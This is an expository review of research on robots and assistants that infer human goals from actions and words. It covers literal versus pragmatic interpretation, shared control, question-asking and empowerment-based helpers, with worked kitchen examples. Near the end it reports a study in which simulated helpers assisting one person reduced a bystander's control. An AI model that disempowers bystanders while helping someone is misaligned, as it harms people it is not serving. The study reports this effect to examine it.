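To make such inferences, an observer has to notice that an action is a message. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people interpret a movement as communicative when it seems unlikely to serve any purpose in the outside world, especially if it is repetitive. They found support for this in communities both with and without integration into the market economy. The looping paths in the tile experiment fit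 this description, but fetching chocolate does not, because the cake needs it anyway. A helper may therefore correctly infer that the cook wants cake without realising that the cook chose the order for the helper's benefit.

### Combining words, steps and helpfulness

People who, unlike the cook, can say a word or two still rely on a partner's common sense. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested this in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*. A participant and a receiver stood on a grid with five items, each with a colour and a shape, and only the participant knew which item was the target. The participant could walk to it or send one word, such as "red" or "circle". Reaching the target earned $0.40 and each step cost $0.05, but sending the word was free.

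A barrier stood near either the participant or the receiver. It did not affect the receiver's path to the target, but it changed which of them could more easily reach another item. Suppose the target is a circle and the only other circle is behind the barrier from the receiver's side. "Circle" could literally mean either. But a helpful receiver can reason that the participant would have fetched the circle behind the barrier herself, so the word must mean the one nearby.

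After exclusions, the researchers analysed 650 trials. In the simpler layouts, participants sent the word that this reasoning favours in 91 per cent of trials when the barrier was near the receiver and in 77 per cent when it was near themselves. They also decided about 30 per cent faster when it was near the receiver. The barrier was probably only part of the reason for choosing that word, since participants usually chose it even when the barrier was near themselves.

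Yun and colleagues compared the participants with a model based on the pragmatic reasoning that Goodman and Frank describe. The model's imagined receiver considers only a word's literal meaning, so it treats both circles as equally likely even when one is much harder to reach. Using the word therefore risked sending the receiver on a long walk to the wrong circle, and the model's rate of using it fell from 17.5 per cent to zero when people used it most.

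In harder layouts, participants needed to consider both the division of work and the other words the signaller could have used. In these layouts, the barrier had no significant effect on their choice of word (65 versus 63 per cent), but they still decided faster when it was near the receiver.

These participants assumed that each partner does the jobs that are easiest for them, an assumption the cake example deliberately excludes. The experiment shows that people consider what a helpful partner would do when they choose a message, but not that they would give up anything to send one, since the words carried no penalty and the receiver was a program that they believed to be intelligent.

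### Giving input to a robot that is already helping

Experiments on shared control come closest to the case of a cook working with a robot. A person steers a machine, usually with a joystick, while a program infers the person's goal from the steering and helps to reach it. Pushing the joystick is a physical action that takes some effort and can also inform the robot. These programs are usually literal robots, in that they assume people steer as they would without help.

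*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) tested a program that helps users guide a robot towards all the likely goals at once, instead of first settling on one. The program's model was based on the assumption that users do not adapt to the assistance, but some changed their strategy and gave only the minimal input needed to guide the robot to the right goal.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, studied such changes directly. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to steer a fast spiked ball into bubbles under three levels of assistance. In the first, they had full control. In the second, the ball followed the average of their input and the program's. In the third, the program alone moved the ball and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person wanted, so pressing a key became an act of communication.

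With partial assistance, 11 participants said they aimed for clusters of bubbles, and 10 said they steered in a general direction and left the fine movements to the program. When the program moved the ball alone, 10 said they pressed keys more or less at random, and 8 said they gave minimal input. Few seem to have used the keys to tell the program what they wanted. They had little reason to, since every bubble was worth the same and the program popped more of them when it had more control. Some also thought the program was ignoring them.

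In a second experiment, 30 people tried to pick up a cup of sweets with a robot arm while the program pulled it towards places where there was no cup. They succeeded in 35 per cent of the first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They improved slightly with practice at the same level of difficulty.

They could not have achieved this by informing the program, because the cups were not among its possible goals. Instead, they had learned how the arm responded and compensated for the pull. One participant described moving the arm around at first just to see how it reacted. Adapting to an assistant therefore differs from signalling to it, and Aronson and Short describe their users as responding to the system's new behaviour.

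In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) had twenty-five people online and ten in a laboratory guide a robot arm towards one of several objects. In half of the trials, a screen showed the robot's percentage estimate of how likely each object was to be the goal. Both groups gave less input when they could see these percentages, and the laboratory group preferred having them.

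The researchers then built the display into their model of the user. The model assigns an input a the cost

Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + b(θ)‖a‖,

where s is the robot's position, θ the goal, b(θ) the displayed belief in that goal, and ‖a‖ the size of the input. A push straight towards the goal shortens the distance by ‖a‖, so its net benefit is (1 − b(θ))‖a‖. If the robot gives the true goal a probability of 0.2, the benefit is 0.8 per unit of input. If it gives the goal 0.9, the benefit is only 0.1. A robot using this model can interpret a lack of input as confirmation that it is right, much as the pragmatic robot treats the flour as evidence of pie.

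The display resembles the test suggested earlier for the cook, in which she hears someone tell the helper about the dessert in advance. If people push partly to inform the robot, they should push less when they can see that it already knows, and they did. But each push also moved the arm, so people who could not see the percentages may have kept pushing only to make sure the arm arrived, not to inform the robot. To separate the two motives, an experiment would need an input that takes the user time or effort, brings the arm no closer to the goal, and helps only by changing what the robot believes.

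## What happens when the robot misjudges whether the human is signalling

People seem to choose informative moves some of the time, so a robot that meets a new cook cannot be sure whether she is signalling. It may wrongly be pragmatic with a literal human or literal with a pedagogic one.

Suppose again that cake has a prior probability of 0.2 and β is 1, and the human starts with flour. If she is literal, the chance that she wants cake is still one in five, but the pragmatic robot puts it at about one in sixty because it mistakes her ordinary habit for a message. If she is pedagogic, one in sixty is correct, and the literal robot's estimate stays too high, at one in five, because it misses her message.

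### When the mistake lowers the payoff

In the kitchen described so far, neither mistake matters at these odds, because the two robots respond to each ingredient in the same way. The robot's confidence matters once it has a riskier option. Suppose that after the flour is on the counter, the robot can also rub butter into it to start the pastry. This saves 1 if she wants pie, but if she wants cake, it spoils the flour and loses 9.

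The pragmatic robot starts the pastry, since it expects to gain 0.98 and lose 0.14. The literal robot expects to gain 0.8 and lose 1.8, so it only brings the dish. The four possible pairings then give these results:

| Human | Robot | Chance that she wants cake after flour | Robot's belief in cake after flour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.016 | 0.016 | 9.05 |
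| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.016 | 0.20 | 8.56 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8.11 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.20 | 0.016 | 7.38 |

Starting the pastry gains 0.50 on average with a pedagogic human and loses 0.73 with a literal one. If the robot had to choose one interpretation permanently, the pragmatic one would be better only if the human was more than 59 per cent likely to be signalling.

### Why the literal robot has the better worst case

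Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order in every game where the human and the robot share one payoff, although some of them may tie. Writing U for the expected payoff, H for the human and R for the robot, their result is

U(H pedagogic, R pragmatic) ≥ U(H pedagogic, R literal) ≥ U(H literal, R literal) ≥ U(H literal, R pragmatic).

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

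1. The pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot cannot do better with her.
2. The pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot's policy is the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with her.

The second step requires only that the pedagogic human does no worse than the literal one, so the theorem allows for people who signal imperfectly. But it assumes that each robot responds optimally to the type of human it models.

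The literal robot's worst result across the two kinds of human is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's worst result. A designer who knows nothing about the users and wants to limit the damage therefore has a good reason to choose the literal robot. But the pragmatic robot can still do better on average. In the earlier version of the kitchen where the human bakes a cake only one time in fifty, the pragmatic robot brings the tin after chocolate, while the literal robot waits. Misreading a literal human there loses only 0.004 on average, so the pragmatic robot does better on average if the chance that she is signalling is above about 15 per cent.

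### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations described earlier, which Ho and colleagues had collected from people who were either just doing the task or teaching it. Each robot saw a demonstration and guessed which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. Its score was the share of correct guesses.

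The pragmatic robot assumed that a teacher maximises the task's reward plus a bonus for actions that raise a literal robot's belief in the true combination. This model used the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations in earlier work. When simulated humans followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers than the literal robot did, as the theorem predicts.

With real people, the order from best to worst was different:

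1. The literal robot with people who were teaching
2. The pragmatic robot with people who were teaching
3. The literal robot with people who were just doing the task
4. The pragmatic robot with people who were just doing the task

The first and last differed by a statistically significant amount, so the worse mismatch was the one the theorem identifies. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan take the ranking as a reason to use a literal robot whether or not people are teaching. But for people who are teaching, the data show only that the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage.

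Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people asked to teach do not always do so. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of the teachers. When they simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

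They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two kinds of behaviour from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the teachers best as a group, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time with simulated teachers of this kind. But people differed a lot. When each simulated teacher used the mixture that best fitted one real person, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

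This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have outperformed the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. They think the stronger argument for the literal robot is that it coped better with these unforeseen differences. They also suggest that designers might do more good by making robots easier to teach than by making them infer more from people's actions.

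The test leaves out much of what matters in the kitchen. The robots guessed after a complete demonstration. The people were teaching another person, so they never saw a robot respond and could not adjust to it.

### The reply from control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong. This gives her more control over the result. Their building task tests this argument well. When the side shape has a prior probability of 0.2, the literal robot always builds the top shape, while the pragmatic robot treats a block at the side as a signal for the side shape.

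If a perfectly rational human is pedagogic, she gets the right shape every time with the pragmatic robot, for a payoff of 2. She averages 1.6 with the literal robot because she never gets the side shape. If she is literal and wants the top shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. Her average over both shapes is 1.2 with the pragmatic robot and 1.6 with the literal one.

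Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe what the human could achieve if she knew how the robot responds, while the theorem compares what she achieves by acting as she already does, so both are right. A literal human might close the gap by learning. After a few wrong shapes, she could find out that a block on top reliably gets her the top shape, and then get 2 every time. With the literal robot she has nothing to learn, because neither of her moves leads to the side shape.

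To decide between them, researchers would need an experiment in which people repeatedly use either the pragmatic or the literal robot, without being told how it interprets them. They would assign both common and rare goals and record the total payoff to the human and robot, including any effort spent on signalling. If the pragmatic robot started behind but overtook the literal one as people got used to it, the result would support Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. If it stayed behind, designers should follow Milli and Dragan. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, people improved only slightly over several attempts, so a short trial might miss the effect. The answer could also differ between a household robot that works with one person for years and a machine in a public place that most people use once.

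### Learning whether she signals

A robot can hold a belief about whether the human is signalling and update it along with its belief about the dessert, rather than commit to one interpretation. Ho and Griffiths see models that infer whether a partner is trying to be informative as a starting point for robots that interpret such situations flexibly.

Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic. If she starts with flour, its belief in cake falls from 0.2 to 0.12, between the beliefs of the other two robots. That probability is still too high for the robot to risk the pastry.

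The robot can then learn from the finished desserts whether the human signals, because a human who signals starts far more of her cakes with chocolate than one who doesn't. One cake that starts with chocolate raises the robot's belief that she signals from 0.50 to 0.78, and one that starts with flour lowers it to 0.06. The robot learns almost nothing from pies, since both kinds of human start them with flour about equally often. If she bakes a cake one day in five, the robot may need a week or more to learn much about whether she signals.

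Milli and Dragan tried a related remedy by giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model of the teachers. This model predicted people's actions much better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the colours did not improve. They show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at revealing what they want. Translated to the kitchen, it covers nine days:

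- On the three cake days, she starts with chocolate twice and flour once.
- On the six pie days, she starts with flour twice and apples four times.

The robot believes that the human is equally likely to want cake or pie. Model A correctly predicts that she starts with flour on a third of cake days and a third of pie days, so when she does, the robot gives each dessert a probability of one half. Model B uses the same rate for cake days but wrongly predicts flour first on two thirds of pie days. It predicts her moves less well, but when she starts with flour, it gives pie a probability of two thirds, which matches how often she wanted pie on the days she started with flour.

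Over the nine days, Model A assigns her moves four times the probability that Model B does. But it assigns the true desserts a combined probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for Model B. Model B does better on the desserts because its mistake about her habits offsets the robot's mistake about how often she bakes pies. A designer who improves one part of a robot's model should therefore check the robot's guesses about goals directly, because the corrected error may have been offsetting another.

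### Waiting for another move, or asking

Waiting is useful when a later move means the same thing from either kind of human. In the kitchen, the second ingredient identifies the dessert whether or not the human is signalling, so the robot no longer needs to know which kind of human it is working with. However, waiting loses 1.5, while a literal robot that sees flour expects to lose only 0.8 by bringing the dish. The robot can often do better by carrying out only the part of its plan that suits both interpretations, which here would mean bringing the dish and leaving the pastry alone.

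So far, the human and robot in the kitchen example could not talk. If the robot could ask which dessert she wants, and the interruption reduced the pair's reward by q, the value of asking would depend on the human. Suppose she is perfectly rational and the robot asks whenever it sees flour. As long as q is below 1, even a human who would otherwise signal does better by starting with flour and answering, so the pair gets 9 − q for either dessert. Without the question, a literal human averages 8.2, so asking helps her if q is below 0.8. A pedagogic human can already get 8.8 by signalling only when she wants cake, so asking helps her only if q is below 0.2.

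A robot that wrongly assumes the human is signalling is also unlikely to ask, because the mistake makes it underestimate how much a question would help. With β = 1, the pragmatic robot thinks cake is so unlikely after flour that it expects a question to save only 0.06. If the human is literal, the question would save 0.8.

### Combining words with moves

People often say something about what they want while they work, and a robot can combine their words with their actions to infer it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built such an assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. It models the human as a planner who works out what both partners should do, starts on her own part, and mentions a few of the planned steps. It uses a language model to estimate how likely her words would be under each plan, and combines this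 with the likelihood of her actions using Bayes' rule.

In one puzzle, the human asks for a red key when there are three. Her movements so far suggest which gem she is after, and therefore which key she needs. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain plausible.

Across 30 puzzles of this kind, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only words gave it 0.55, and one that used only actions gave it 0.31. In 25 simulated household tasks, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The assistant's judgements about goals in the puzzles also correlated strongly (r = 0.93) with those of 100 people who saw the same situations.

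This assistant expects the human to assume that her partner will do its part of the plan. In the kitchen, she would expect the robot to bring the right vessel anyway, so she would have no reason to fetch the chocolate first. The model gives her first moves the same probabilities as the literal human's, so the robot ends up with the same beliefs as the literal robot. It treats her words, but not the order of her actions, as intended to inform, and therefore cannot mistake an ordinary flour-first start for a message.

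Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that an assistant should not treat its own actions as evidence about the human's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that has been standing still might conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. They left assistants that ask questions to future work.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added questions and removed the fixed list of goals. Their system, BALI, uses a language model to propose goals that fit what the person has said and done, and revises them after each step. It then looks a few steps ahead and picks an action that fits the most plausible goals. It asks a question when

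H(g) > C(t) log n,

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief about the goal and n is the number of goals it is considering. C(t) is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. From a set of candidate questions, it picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, asking whether a dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait.

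Under this rule, a literal robot that saw flour would ask about the dessert if C(t) was below 0.72, while a pragmatic robot would ask only if C(t) was below 0.12. The rule ignores how much a wrong guess would lose, so these thresholds stay the same whether choosing the wrong vessel loses 4 or 10.

The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, each with one of 30 recipes. The simulated cook stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and then took turns with the robot. Recipes averaged about 23 steps. A mistake here is any step beyond those the recipe needed.

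| Method | Mistakes per session | Steps with the correct goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the stated preferences | 13.1 | 56% |
| Dialogue alone | 13.4 | 57% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions and a larger language model | 3.1 | 79% |

Combining words and actions more than halved the robot's mistakes, even though it was hardly better at naming the exact recipe. The right recipe was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, which was usually enough for it to choose a useful step. Asking questions, only about two per session, then helped it identify the right one.

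The simulated cooks followed their recipes without error and had no reason to order their actions for the robot's benefit, so these results do not show how BALI would handle deliberate signals. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with real people and a robot arm. In one, the person asked for something healthy and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl, and the person chose the bowl, which suggested a salad. The robot still took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, and in many kitchens the person would fetch the next ingredient sooner than that.

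### Helping without inferring the goal

Some researchers avoid the problem by building helpers that do not try to work out what the human wants. These helpers try to increase her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next. For a state s it is

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is a sequence of her actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

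In the kitchen, a simple version of this helper would count the desserts the human could still finish without changing the vessel. Waiting leaves two and bringing a vessel leaves one, so it would always wait. A human who starts with flour then gets 7.5 for either dessert. With a robot that bets on pie, she would get 5 if she wanted cake and 9 if she wanted pie. If the probability that she wants cake is 0.2, the average for a perfectly rational literal human falls from 8.2 with that robot to 7.5 with this helper. Because the helper always waits, it can neither misread a signal nor use one, so starting with chocolate would only reduce her payoff to 6.5.

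*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the empowerment approach with goal inference in a simulated grid where a human was surrounded by heavy blocks that a robot could move. Goal inference always succeeded when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one, and the human needed 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded only 50 per cent of the time when every square was a possible goal, and 55 per cent when the short list omitted the true goal. The empowerment helper always succeeded, but the human needed 4.8 steps.

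Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the human's true goal. She had no other useful move, so she stood next to the block and waited, and the robot learned nothing more about her goal. An empowerment helper would have moved the block because it was in her way, without needing to know why she was standing there.

In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that was also rewarded for keeping the craft easy to control. Both copilots could use the player's last 20 inputs and learned from whether the craft landed at the right place. Both could therefore learn about the goal, and the improvement came from adding the reward for ease of control.

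Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the approach to larger tasks. They measured how much the human's actions influence later states given how she already behaves, which is easier to estimate than the most influence she could have. In three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, their helper scored higher than one that inferred the reward:

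| Layout | Empowerment helper | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference helper did little or no better than random actions, so it was a weak baseline. The partners were programs that imitated people, not real users.

Myers and colleagues also proved that more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the human's average reward, if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. This assumption fails in the kitchen, because only two outcomes matter to her and one is four times as likely as the other. Keeping options open can even work against what somebody wants, as in their example of a family that decides to have a child and so gives up many possible holidays.

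A helper also has to consider whose options it protects. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that helping one person in simulated grids could reduce a bystander's control. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments they generated, depending strongly on the helper's objective and abilities.

A later version of the idea relies more on what the person has already done. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write only what the programmer would predictably write next, and to stop where she has a real choice to make. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. In the kitchen, a robot that was allowed to fetch ingredients could bring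 the flour, which both desserts need, and leave the filling to her.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an ordinary one that wrote suggestions of limited length. This assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. Ellis and colleagues argue that asking questions can interrupt people's work and burden them. They did not compare their assistant with one that asks, so the study does not show that staying silent is better than asking.

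This assistant never names a goal, but it bases its predictions on the program so far, so they depend on what the programmer chose to write first. If she begins with an unusual function that shows what she is building, the next lines may become easier to predict, and the assistant can write more of them. It learned from programs that a language model wrote without a helper to inform. Like the literal robot, it can therefore benefit from an informative first step, but nothing in its training would lead it to treat an ordinary first step as a signal.
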